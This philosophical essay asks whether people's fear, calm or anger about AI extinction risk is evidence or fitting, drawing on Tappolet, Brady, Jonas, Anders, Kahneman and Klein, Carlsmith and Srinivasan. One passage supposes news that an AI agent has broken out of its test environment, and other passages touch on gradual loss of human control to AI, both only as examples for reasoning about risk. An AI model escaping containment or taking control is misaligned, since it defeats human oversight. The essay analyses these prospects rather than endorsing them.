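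A critic could reply that a calm committee can put consent and fairness on a checklist. Roeser's view implies that people who had never felt indignation or sympathy could read the list but would not fully understand why those items were on it. That is hard to test, because everyone on a real committee has had those feelings. The critic may still be right that committee members do not need to feel them during the meeting. Either way, Roeser's argument gives Martin a reason to consult his feelings, and Ruth's, when he considers whether anyone may run a risk of that size, but no reason to change his estimate.

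### Asking for reasons

Michael Brady thinks fear is useful because it prompts people to find out whether there is anything to fear, but he denies that the fear itself is evidence. If a man says that a car is red because he can see it, and the light is good, nobody asks him to justify seeing it as red. But if he says that Sarah is admirable and someone asks why, "I admire her" is a poor answer. He needs to mention something she has done. Brady concludes that the real evidence is her achievements, not the man's admiration.

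According to Monteleone's review of *Emotional Insight*, Brady lets emotions stand in for evidence temporarily. A man who is terrified of a lion may treat his terror as a sign of danger until he has looked properly. Once he has noticed the claws and teeth, his fear adds no further justification for believing he is in danger. Brady thinks the first flash of fear is crude because it comes from mechanisms that evolved to be fast. Fear becomes more useful afterwards, when it keeps the man's attention on the lion and he can correct his first impression.

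Tappolet answers that people also support their perceptions, for example by pointing out of the window to convince a friend that it is raining. She thinks we can ask for reasons for fear because whether a dog is dangerous depends on its other features, such as sharp teeth and a short temper, and that this fact about danger doesn't stop fear from justifying a belief by default. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* treats the objection as an argument that emotions can never be conclusive reasons for beliefs about value, and rejects it. Even if that argument worked, it would matter little for AI, where hardly any of the evidence is conclusive.

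Tappolet and Brady could both advise Ruth to work out what frightens her about AI. They would disagree only if she looked hard and found nothing she could name. Tappolet would say that her fear still gives her a weak reason to believe that AI is dangerous, while Brady would say that it only stands in for a reason she never found.

Monteleone likes much of Brady's account but doubts that emotions by themselves make people look for the truth. When someone honks at a dangerous driver, the driver often gets angry, and his anger helps him shift the blame instead of finding out who nearly caused the accident. An angry person is also more likely to notice evidence of wrongdoing. If fear works in the same way, Ruth will find reasons to be afraid of AI whether or not they are good ones, so she should not give much weight to having found some.

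### Fear that outlasts a judgment

Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists against the person's own judgment. *Response to Nancy Daukas* (Jones 2012) gives examples ranging from phobias to ordinary emotional lag, as when someone stays angry for a while after realising that the anger rested on a mistake. A sceptic who has read the case for AI catastrophe and rejected it, but still lies awake worrying about it, has a recalcitrant fear.

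Tappolet sees recalcitrant emotions, which persist even when we judge them to be mistaken, as support for the perceptual theory, because visual illusions persist in the same way. Bennett Helm thinks they count against it. Nobody calls people irrational because a straight stick half under water looks bent to them when they know it is straight, but we do think there is something irrational about a man terrified of a spider he knows to be harmless. Brady suggests that the man is wasting his attention, since he keeps checking for a danger he has already ruled out. Tappolet replies that this explanation doesn't work for every emotion. If someone feels slightly disgusted by a tiny bug in her salad, while judging that there is nothing disgusting about it, her attention may shift away for a moment, and it is not clear that this is a problem.

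Her own explanation is that people can retrain their emotions but not their eyes. Even rhesus monkeys, which seem to be born ready to fear snakes, start to fear them only after seeing other monkeys do so. Humans can also change what they fear, if only by moving to different surroundings. When we call a fear irrational, we are partly saying that the person should do something about it, whereas nobody can stop a straight stick from looking bent in water.

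Sometimes, though, the judgment needs to change. Tappolet points out that someone who feels afraid on a street at night may be right to be afraid, even if they judge that there is nothing to fear. Jones thinks emotions can correct bad judgments about value precisely because they don't automatically conform to them. Philosophers often cite Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck thinks this is weakness, but his principles are wrong and he is right to feel sympathy for Jim.

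The sceptic who lies awake therefore has a reason to check what he has rejected. Perhaps he was convinced that robots are too clumsy to carry out a takeover, but he dreads that people will gradually hand over control voluntarily. In that case his arguments never addressed his fear. If he finds that they did, and the fear still doesn't change, it has probably stopped responding to anything about AI. Martin should check too, because he believes the danger is serious and feels nothing, so his calm conflicts with his judgment as much as the sceptic's fear conflicts with his.

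### Whether emotions represent anything

The perceptual theory would fail if emotions did not represent anything. Many philosophers think a fitting emotion is accurate in the way a true belief is, but Naar (2021) argues in *The fittingness of emotions* that this comparison is mistaken. Someone who fears a harmless dog seems to make two mistakes, taking the dog to be a threat and fearing it. Either mistake might occur without the other, just as someone could think too highly of a saucer of mud without wanting it.

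Naar also compares emotions with actions. An offensive remark can make both anger and retaliation appropriate, seemingly in the same way. But a retaliatory slap does not represent the remark as offensive, so it cannot be appropriate because it represents the remark accurately. Unlike truth, appropriateness can also be judged relative to a person's evidence. If someone has excellent but misleading evidence that a fraud is a hero, we can say that his admiration is appropriate from his point of view, though not in fact. It makes no sense to say that a belief is true in fact but false from his point of view. Naar concludes that whether an emotion is fitting depends on what the object gives us reason to feel.

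Naar allows that emotions might also represent things, but Pál-Wallin (2025) doubts this in *Affective Engagement*. A person must see, remember or imagine a grizzly bear before fearing it, and any of those states can already present the bear as dangerous, so Pál-Wallin sees no need to suppose that the fear does too. He thinks emotions are ways of engaging with the world that express what we care about, so whether an emotion fits depends partly on who has it. This may make little difference between Ruth and Martin in the case of extinction, since both presumably care whether humanity survives.

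Tappolet discusses a related worry from Jérôme Dokic and Stéphane Lemaire that emotions may be like red flags attached to information from other sources. She replies in part that we can see shapes without relying on other sources, so there is no obvious reason we could not perceive dangers the same way. This makes the perceptual theory possible, but it does not show that fear ever adds information of its own.

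If Pál-Wallin is right, fear is not a perception of danger and cannot justify a belief the way sight does, but it could still be evidence. Smoke does not represent fire, but it is evidence of fire because there is usually more smoke when something is burning. Fear would likewise be evidence of danger if people were more likely to be afraid when there was danger than when there was not. Researchers can ask whether this is true before philosophers agree on what emotions are.

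### How far fear should move an estimate

Suppose a nervous new recruit is checking 100 computer systems, 10 of which have a serious security weakness. He becomes afraid when he looks at 8 of the 10 weak systems (80%) and 54 of the 90 sound ones (60%). Of the 62 systems that frighten him, only 8 are weak, or about 13%. Before he felt anything, the chance that any one system was weak was 10%, so his fear raises that chance only slightly.

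In a hypothetical example, a veteran evaluator checks a hundred AI systems, ten of which are weak. She is afraid of 80% of the weak systems and 10% of the sound ones, or 8 weak systems and 9 sound ones. When she is afraid of a system, the chance that it is weak is about 47%, compared with 10% for the whole group.

Statisticians compare the two with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the fear if there is danger, divided by its probability if there is not. It comes to 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, for the recruit and 0.8 / 0.1, or 8, for the veteran. To update an estimate, one multiplies the odds by the ratio:

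odds of danger after the fear = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 8 gives 8 to 9, which is the veteran's 47%. Fear raises the probability of danger only if its likelihood ratio is greater than 1. If someone would be just as likely to feel afraid with no danger present, the ratio is 1 and the fear should not change the probability.

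The recruit and the veteran catch the same number of weak systems but differ in how often they are afraid for no reason, so a list of fears that came true would not show which of them to trust. Nine of the veteran's 17 alarms are false, but a system is still far more likely to be weak if she fears it, so it would be a mistake to ignore her because she is usually wrong. Tappolet says that emotions misfire "more often than not", since we fear many harmless things and get angry with many people who have done nothing offensive. She may be right, but fear that misfires that often could still be useful evidence.

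Calm is evidence too, whenever fear is. These are the chances that a system is weak, depending on how each of them feels about it:

| | Afraid | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | 13% | 5% |
| Veteran | 47% | 2% |

The recruit is afraid so often that his calm is more informative than his fear. His calm cuts the chance of a weakness by almost half, while his fear raises it by less than a third. If Ruth has expected disaster all her life, her dread of AI is likewise less informative than her calm would be, and her friends should take more notice if she ever stops worrying about something.

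Nobody can fill in these numbers for extinction, because we cannot look at a hundred worlds and count the frightened people in the safe ones. But we can easily imagine Ruth being terrified in a world where AI turns out to be harmless. The same films would be showing, and some researchers might still have warned of a 10% chance. Since dread also tends not to depend on the odds, the likelihood ratio of an ordinary person's dread is probably not much above 1.

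### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a fear with a high likelihood ratio adds nothing to an estimate that already accounts for everything that caused the fear. Suppose Ruth and Martin both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, then read that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment. They agree that such news is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. Their odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance.

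The news also terrifies Ruth. Suppose it would have terrified her just as much whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Once she has taken the news into account, her terror has a likelihood ratio of 1, and her estimate should stay at 25%. If she treats the terror as a second piece of evidence, as strong as the first, she will count the same news twice, multiplying the odds by three again to reach 9 to 9, or 50%.

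The same goes for the man's terror of the lion. Tappolet would say the terror was evidence until the man noticed the claws and teeth, and Brady would say it was a substitute for evidence, but they can agree about what he should believe at each stage.

Most fears have more than one cause, so a fear can reflect both evidence that other people already have and evidence that they don't. A nurse might be worried about a baby because of its chart, which the doctor has also read, and because of a slight change in its colour, which the doctor has missed. The doctor should give her worry some weight, but less than if he had not seen the chart. Likewise, Ruth's fear might reflect something she noticed in an argument about AI but could not put into words. One test is whether a clearly worse version of the argument would have frightened her just as much. If it would, her fear is not evidence of how good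 the argument is. Fear can be more informative to other people when they have no access to what caused it, as when someone inside an AI company is frightened by unpublished results.

### When a gut reaction is reliable

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that people's intuitions go wrong, while Klein spent much of his studying firefighters whose intuitions were remarkably good. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, but mostly agreed. Both think that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition, like a child's ability to tell that an animal is a dog without being able to say how. People can develop it only if their surroundings are regular enough to contain reliable cues and they have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn those cues.

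Fire commanders meet both conditions. A building usually shows some sign that it is about to collapse, and an experienced commander has been to many fires and seen what happened next. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political events for years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible because chance can change the course of history. As an example, they ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

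Feeling certain is not one of the conditions. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about each new candidate. The strength of Ruth's dread, or of Martin's confidence that things will be fine, is therefore a poor guide to whether the feeling is right.

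Suppose a security engineer with ten years' experience feels uneasy about the closed environment in which her company plans to test an AI agent, but can't say why. Computer systems are fairly regular, and the same kinds of weakness recur. If her colleagues try to break in, they may learn within days whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein also regard the ability to notice something unusual as a mark of real expertise. Her colleagues would be wise to postpone the test and look for what is bothering her.

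Her feedback is imperfect. If an intruder gets in and nobody notices, she will go on thinking the system was sound. If her colleagues strengthen every system that worries her, she will never learn which of her worries were groundless. In extreme cases, feedback can make a bad intuition look excellent. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease. The engineer can protect herself against milder versions of this mistake by writing down how she feels about each system before anyone tests it, including the ones that don't worry her. After a hundred systems, she will have a rough idea of whether she is more like the recruit or the veteran.

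However good her record is, it covers only the kind of system she has dealt with. Her experience will help her less if an AI agent attacks in ways that no human intruder has tried, and it certainly does not extend to human extinction. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and give the example of auditors, who may be very good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, AI researchers often find out quickly whether an experiment has worked, but none has ever had feedback on a prediction of human extinction.

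Ruth's dread of extinction meets neither condition. There have been no AI catastrophes from which she could have learned the warning signs, and if one happens, the feedback will come too late to help. Kahneman and Klein consider intuitions without such a basis less trustworthy, though not always wrong. Martin's calm has no better basis than her dread, so neither feeling should move an estimate much.

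Ruth has had much more practice at telling when someone is treating her unfairly than at predicting extinction. Like most adults, she has often dealt with people who took risks at her expense or made decisions for her without asking, and she has sometimes found out soon afterwards that she had misjudged them. This feedback was far from perfect, since her friends probably took her side even when she was wrong. But if she feels that AI companies have no right to impose this risk on her, her greater experience is a reason to give that feeling more weight than her dread, though the feeling is about whether they should be taking the risk and not about how large the risk is.

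## The case for cultivating fear of unprecedented dangers

Nobody has practice at fearing human extinction, so Ruth's dread is a poor guide to the odds, but most people's fear could also fall far short of the danger. Some philosophers think people usually fear vast, new threats too little. Daily life teaches people to fear fierce dogs and icy roads, and a danger that resembles neither may leave them unmoved however serious it is. On this view, Martin is the one who needs to correct his feelings, and he may have to work at being afraid.

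### Jonas on learning from fear

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the best-known argument for this view in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought earlier moral philosophers could concentrate on how people treat their contemporaries because nobody was powerful enough to ruin life for people born centuries later. Modern technology gave people that power, but their feelings did not change. Jonas worried less about nuclear war, which someone has to decide to start, than about pollution and the exhaustion of the planet, to which people contribute just by living in an industrial society.

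Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". In *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, Ferguson (2025) connects the phrase with an older sense of "heuristic", a way of discovering something. People struggle to say what is good for humanity and disagree about it, but they quickly recognise a threat to it. A woman who has never thought about press freedom may learn how much she values it when the government closes the newspapers. Jonas therefore wanted moral philosophers to "consult our fears prior to our wishes".

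Martin could try this with AI by imagining a future in which AI systems make every important decision well and keep everyone comfortable. If the thought appals him, he has learned that he cares about humans running their own affairs as well as about their survival, but his reaction is not evidence of how likely that future is.

Jonas also held that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. One of his reasons is that evolution can tolerate mistakes because it proceeds by small steps, and modern technology's steps are too large for that. Another is that people find it hard to change course once they depend on a technology, so they need to heed warnings early.

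Jonas's main reason was that, although almost any action puts someone else's interests at some risk, nobody may stake everything that other people have except to prevent something equally terrible. People can live without the best possible future, so he thought nobody may risk extinction to reach it. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in a gamble.

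This is a rule about what to do, and it doesn't make forecasts of bad outcomes more likely to come true. If Ruth raised her estimate of the risk of extinction from 10% to 20% because extinction would be so terrible, and then demanded extra caution for the same reason, she would be counting its badness twice.

Jonas derived two duties from this. The first is to find out about the distant effects of technology and picture them. The second is to summon a feeling that suits the picture. People usually fear for themselves without trying, but it takes effort to fear for people who will be alive in 2150, whom nobody has met. Jonas thought this effort mattered because people rarely act on a duty they don't feel.

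Nobody can become afraid on command. Ferguson answers this difficulty with Aristotle's view that fear comes from imagining a future evil and that imagining is at least partly up to us. For example, a driver approaching a junction where she once nearly crashed can deliberately recall the near miss, and she will probably slow down. On this reading, Jonas asks people to imagine future evils, whether or not much fear follows.

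Ferguson doubts, however, that people need fear before they will take future generations seriously, and suspects that Jonas made this psychological claim without empirical evidence. The AI case supports this doubt, since many of the people Carlsmith met while working on AI risk accepted the argument and felt little. If Martin votes and donates as someone who believes the 10% figure should, it isn't clear how his calm has harmed anyone.

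### Anders on the limits of imagination

In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), the philosopher Günther Anders tried to explain why people do not feel such fear. According to Aphelis, the radio report of the bombing of Hiroshima had left him in a stupor, and he could not write about it for years. He concluded that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine. He wrote that a person can repent of one murder and perhaps imagine ten, but that destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever".

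Anders called this the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave humans fire. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes him calling modern people "inverted Utopians". He meant that modern people can't imagine what they build, while ordinary utopians have ideas they can't carry out.

Anders also blamed the division of labour. People assume nuclear weapons are a matter for politicians and generals. Since they aren't allowed to interfere, they come to feel they don't need to, and they leave the fear to someone else. Martin may have left his fear to AI safety researchers in much the same way. Anders thought nobody was competent to decide about the end of the world on everyone else's behalf. He told his readers to have "the courage to be afraid" and to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger warranted.

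Anders's instruction was easier to follow in 1957 than it is with AI, because his readers knew what an atomic bomb did to a city and had something definite to picture. Carlsmith once asked a colleague how he should imagine an AI killing everyone, and the colleague said "whirling knives". Failing to picture something nobody can describe is not obviously a moral failing. People also have to estimate the size of a danger before they can match their fear to it.

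Dawsey (2026) makes a different criticism in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, written for a socialist magazine. He objects that Anders treats the gap as a weakness of humanity in general and says too little about capitalism, which shapes what gets made. The same objection could apply to AI, since a few companies build the most powerful systems. Saying "we cannot imagine what we are making" understates the responsibility of people who chose to build these systems and have warned about them themselves.

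### Experiments on large numbers

Psychologists have tested claims close to Anders's. Scope neglect is their term for concern that barely changes with the size of a problem, and psychic numbing is their term for feelings that weaken as the number of victims grows. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk. They preferred saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. In the *Compassion Fade* experiments, people felt warmest about helping when one person was in danger. Those feelings began to weaken with just two, and donations fell too.

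Other researchers have had trouble repeating such results. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues reran two of the 1997 studies. FORRT's database of replications, in the entry *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, lists the outcome as mixed because three attempts at the first study found the opposite effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference in effectiveness between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many. So it is doubtful that feelings generally shrink as numbers rise, but Anders could still be right that they don't grow nearly fast enough.

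In the most relevant experiment, reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

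With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only deaths will find the first step worse. But humanity could recover from the first catastrophe and not from the second. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of the question, thought that this made the second difference greater. Few participants agreed with him unprompted. Other groups answered a changed version of the question, and these are the shares of each group who thought the second difference was greater:

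| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A short text asks people to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a very long and wonderful future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

Reading a few sentences about the long term roughly doubled the share of participants who thought extinction uniquely bad. This fits Jonas's view that people overlook the distant future until someone makes them picture it. But Schubert and colleagues think participants forgot about everyone who would never be born because they felt so strongly for the immediate victims, not because they felt too little. If so, more dread of the same kind could make the oversight worse. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were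 also more likely to agree with Parfit, which suggests that thinking helps at least as much as fear. Some of those who still disagreed after the prompt may have a different moral view.

In a survey reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some of whom were first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it deserved top priority. This group then gave a lower threshold for extinction, with a median of 9.5% compared with 20% in the other group.

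Yet they were hardly more willing to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare, education and other current concerns. On a scale from −3 to +3, they averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A short course in multiplying the size of a harm by its probability didn't change people's priorities either. Hopelessness probably doesn't explain this, since 92% of people in one of the surveys thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

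Jonas might have predicted the result, because he thought that people who accept an argument still need what he called an "arc of sentiment" to get from the argument to action. But Coleman and colleagues didn't try to frighten anyone, so their experiments don't show that fear would have worked when arithmetic didn't.

### Predictable alarm

Jonas and Anders asked people to feel more fear. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith argues that some people should also raise their estimate of the risk now, if they can foresee that powerful AI will alarm them when they encounter it. He had noticed that each new model made many people much more worried, even when the progress was no surprise.

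A rational person can sometimes predict which way their estimate will move, contrary to a common misconception. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election should expect to become certain when they open the newspaper. Their current estimate only has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Here, a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of dropping to zero average out to 99%.

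Carlsmith applies this to GPT-6, which was still years away when he wrote. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, she will put it at 10%. Her estimate today should be:

(80% × 50%) + (20% × 10%) = 42%

But GPT-6 seems unreal to her today, so if someone asks, she may just say 10%. Or she may work through the two cases without imagining either properly, and guess that a scary GPT-6 would only raise her estimate to 20%, which gives her (80% × 20%) + (20% × 10%), or 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and frightens her, her estimate will jump to 50% even though nothing unexpected has happened.

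The inconsistency could in principle cost her money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. She agrees to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, because she expects to value it at $20 by then. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary, she values the ticket at $50 but still has to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These estimates implied that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% once such systems were in front of him. He realised he expected to be much more worried than that. If he had expected to put it at 20%, for instance, his 2021 estimate should have been at least 13% (65% × 20%). He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

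The same reasoning limits how much anyone can expect their worry to grow. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% but sees a 30% chance of putting it at 10% in five years is inconsistent, because that possibility alone implies a risk of at least 3% today. The rule applies equally to someone who is nearly certain of doom and can imagine becoming more hopeful.

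Some increase in worry is still reasonable. In an example that Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill them. This puts their chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign one mile down saying so. They will probably see no sign, and then their estimate should rise to 10%, but not to 50%, because the missing sign is not evidence about the waterfall's size.

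The argument works only if the future alarm deserves trust. Carlsmith describes someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but who has no reason to raise her estimate now. He trusts his own future reactions to AI more, because he will have far more information by then and because some things are hard to take in from a distance. For example, a journalist may know the number of casualties without understanding, as a soldier does, what a casualty is.

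Seeing something up close can also mislead people. In 2023 Carlsmith saw a picture from an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a game-like world and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation, though he had fully expected such experiments. He thinks his gut feelings had lagged behind what he already knew, but he could equally have overreacted to a charming picture. If a powerful AI would frighten someone just as much whether or not it was dangerous, expecting to be frightened gives them no reason to change their estimate of the danger.

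Carlsmith's arithmetic also applies only to probability estimates. Martin could be calm about a 10% chance today and terrified of it in 2030 without changing his estimate, just as a man who has always known he will die may be shaken by a diagnosis. That would show that his feelings had not caught up with his beliefs, and Jonas's advice to use his imagination would then be more relevant than the arithmetic.

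### Anxiety and inquiry

The philosopher Charlie Kurth's account suggests that unease can be useful even if it doesn't show how likely a danger is. *The Anxious Mind* (2018) distinguishes fear, which responds to a clear and present danger, from anxiety, which responds to uncertainty about a possible threat or about what to do. Fear makes people fight, flee or freeze, while anxiety makes them cautious and curious. A hiker who meets a bear wants to get away. If she finds only fresh tracks, she does better to stop, look around and consider whether there is another path.

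Kurth thinks anxiety about a hard choice is worth cultivating because it makes people question their first answer. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. The decision makes her anxious, so she visits a second home and talks to his doctor again. Her anxiety is a response to uncertainty, not evidence that moving him would be wrong. It is useful if it leaves her better informed, whatever she decides.

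Brady also thinks that emotions prompt people to investigate, but Kurth's account suits AI particularly well because so much about the danger is uncertain. Ruth's terror makes her want to escape a danger she can't run from. A little anxiety might be more useful to Martin, who accepted the 10% figure without asking where it came from. It could prompt him to examine the arguments behind the figure, and he might then settle on 2% or 30%. He should be suspicious of any exercise that could only raise his estimate.

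Anxious people don't always inquire well. Someone worried about a lump may put off seeing a doctor, or read only about cancer. An anxious reader of the case for AI catastrophe should therefore read its best critics too. Even fitting anxiety can also be bad for the person who feels it, as Fritz argues.

### Objections to cultivated fear

Jonas's rule of giving priority to bad forecasts can rule out every option. Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle, which tells people to avoid actions that might cause grave harm. Developing AI might lead to extinction, but so might delaying it, if there is a pandemic that a more advanced AI could have stopped. Suppose going ahead carries a 10% risk of extinction, while waiting ten years would cut that to 5% but add a 1% risk of extinction from a pandemic. A rule against ever gambling with humanity's existence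 forbids both choices. Waiting is safer, at about 6% compared with 10%, but people can only find that out by comparing probabilities, and going ahead would be safer if the risk from a pandemic were high enough.

Part of Jonas's argument about gambling still holds. He allowed people to risk everything to prevent an equal disaster, but not to improve lives that were already tolerable. So a company could not justify a 10% risk of extinction by promising cheaper goods or faster growth. It could cite the pandemic, but would then need to show that the pandemic was a serious threat and that AI was likely to stop it.

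People can also direct an imagined fear at anything. The essay in The Brooklyn Rail replaces "atom" with "climate" in Anders's writings, and much of what he wrote still makes sense. "AI" would fit just as well, and "comet" would have fit in 1910, during the scare over Halley's comet. A sceptic could use the same exercise to stir up fear of a world government that bans computers. Aristotle compared people overcome by strong emotion to hasty servants who run off before hearing the whole order.

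Jonas had a partial answer, since he wanted people to study a technology's effects before trying to feel anything about them. But he accepted "merely conjectural" forecasts, and that standard would rule out few fears. It would be safer for people to estimate the risk first and use their imagination only to bring their feelings into line with the estimate. They could then imagine the consequences of too much caution just as vividly.

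Fear of this kind can also be used to justify limits on freedom. Ferguson reports that Jonas thought a well-informed, well-meaning tyranny might handle the coming dangers better than liberal democracy, and that he defended temporary limits on freedom for the sake of survival. Jonas's own method counts against this remedy, because people who imagine losing control over their future to a machine often discover how much they value governing themselves, and a human tyrant would also take away their self-government.

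Finally, attention spent on one danger may not be available for others. Fear of AI doesn't seem to crowd out other worries when people read a few headlines, but Anders wanted much more than that. He told his readers to make "Atom" their first thought every morning. Jonas thought environmental ruin a greater threat than nuclear war, so he would presumably have chosen a different word, and the two dangers can't both come first. Martin could instead spend an afternoon imagining an AI catastrophe as concretely as he can before deciding how to vote or where to donate. That would take little attention from his other concerns, far less than a lifelong daily practice would.

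## Whether anger at AI developers is justified

When Ruth reads that a researcher at an AI company puts the chance of extinction above 10%, she is afraid, but she is also angry that nobody asked her whether to take that risk. Unlike her fear, her anger is about what people are already doing, so it could be justified even if AI never causes a catastrophe.

Philosophers have long argued about whether anger does more harm than good. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, asks instead whether anger can be the right response to a situation even when it makes the situation worse. She begins with a 1965 debate at Cambridge, in which the writer James Baldwin described what white Americans had done to black Americans. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, agreed that the situation was "dastardly" but asked what anyone should do about it now, and warned that white people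 would meet a radical confrontation with force. Srinivasan notes that Buckley claimed only that anger wouldn't help, not that Baldwin was wrong to be angry.

### Srinivasan's conditions

Anger differs from disappointment because being angry about something involves seeing it as a moral violation. A man who is disappointed that a friend missed his party wishes she had come, but if he is angry, he feels that she should have come. His anger is apt only if she did something wrong, such as breaking a promise.

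He also needs a reason for his anger, which for Srinivasan probably means one he knows about. If his friend has betrayed him and he hasn't found out, there is a reason for him to be angry, but he doesn't have it yet. That reason must be what makes him angry, so he fails the test if he gets angry at everything his friend does. His anger must also be proportionate. Srinivasan's example of disproportionate anger is someone who learns that a friend lied about liking a meal and is furious for the rest of their life.

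She thinks people can be aptly angry without always getting the target and the strength exactly right, just as they can know things without being perfect reasoners.

Ruth's complaint is that AI developers are imposing a risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it. She can't claim to know that the risk is 10%, because well-informed people disagree about it so widely. If her anger depends on that figure and the real risk is negligible, her anger is at best an understandable mistake, which Srinivasan would call excused but inapt.

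But Ruth has a reason to be angry that holds even if advanced AI turns out to be harmless. She knows that some people who build it have said they think it might kill everyone, and that they have carried on building it. If a man aims a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing it might be loaded, he does something wrong even if it turns out to be empty. So a sceptic could think Ruth has nothing to fear and still agree that she is right to be angry with developers who believe in the danger. A developer who has good grounds for thinking the risk is tiny gives her much less reason to be angry.

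Ruth's anger also has to be about the risk. The illustrator who is furious that a company trained its models on her drawings may say she is angry about extinction too. If payment for the drawings would end her anger, it was about the drawings. That anger may well be apt, but as a response to a different wrong. She could be honestly mistaken about this, since people sometimes don't know what they are angry about.

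Proportion is the hardest condition to apply. Anger cannot scale with expected deaths, because a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million of them, and nobody can be millions of times angrier with an executive than with a drunk driver. It makes more sense to match anger to how badly someone acted, which depends on how much danger they thought there was, how careful they were and what else they could have done. A range of strengths may still be proportionate, as Mason argues for emotions in general, but lifelong hatred of a newly hired billing engineer would be well outside it.

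### Whether imposing a risk wrongs anyone

It is unclear whether a developer who risks a catastrophe wrongs anyone if the catastrophe never happens. Jotwell (2013), a site where legal scholars review recent work, gives an example. A man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a woman eating dinner, who doesn't know he is there. He pulls the trigger and nothing happens. He has exposed her to a 17% chance of being shot, but she finishes her dinner unaffected.

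Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk of harm on someone affects their interest in autonomy. A review in Jotwell explains that a risk can limit a person's options in the same way as traps laid where she might walk. Even if she never steps on one, she had fewer safe paths. The reviewer doubts that this applies to the woman at dinner. Once the danger has passed, she has the same options as before, and unless she finds out and is distressed, it is hard to see how she has become less free.

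One possible reply is that people can be wronged without ending up worse off. If a man reads his flatmate's diary and puts it back where it was, he wrongs her even if she never finds out. Oberdiek's view is also easier to defend in the AI case than in the revolver case, because the risk from AI lasts for years and people know about it. A woman deciding whether to have children, or to spend ten years training as a surgeon, has to plan around a danger she did not choose.

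Other philosophers say that imposing the risk is wrong because the risk is itself a harm. Maheshwari (2021) argues in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* that this explanation works only when the risk has harmful consequences for the people who bear it, and so only in a narrow range of cases. Ruth's lost sleep might be one of these consequences. But if her complaint depended on lost sleep, Martin, who faces the same danger but sleeps well, would have no complaint. A baseless panic would also keep people awake, and developers are not to blame for every fear people have about them.

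People may be more certain that reckless behaviour is wrong than of any theory about why. *Political Rage and the Value of Valuing* (Rapstine, 2023) describes a father who takes his sick daughter to hospital, where a junior doctor notices that her senior colleague has repeatedly failed to check whether medicines are safe to take together. She checks them herself and catches a mistake that could have killed the girl. The father feels relief, then gratitude, then anger at the senior doctor. Few people would tell him he has nothing to be angry about just because his daughter is fine.

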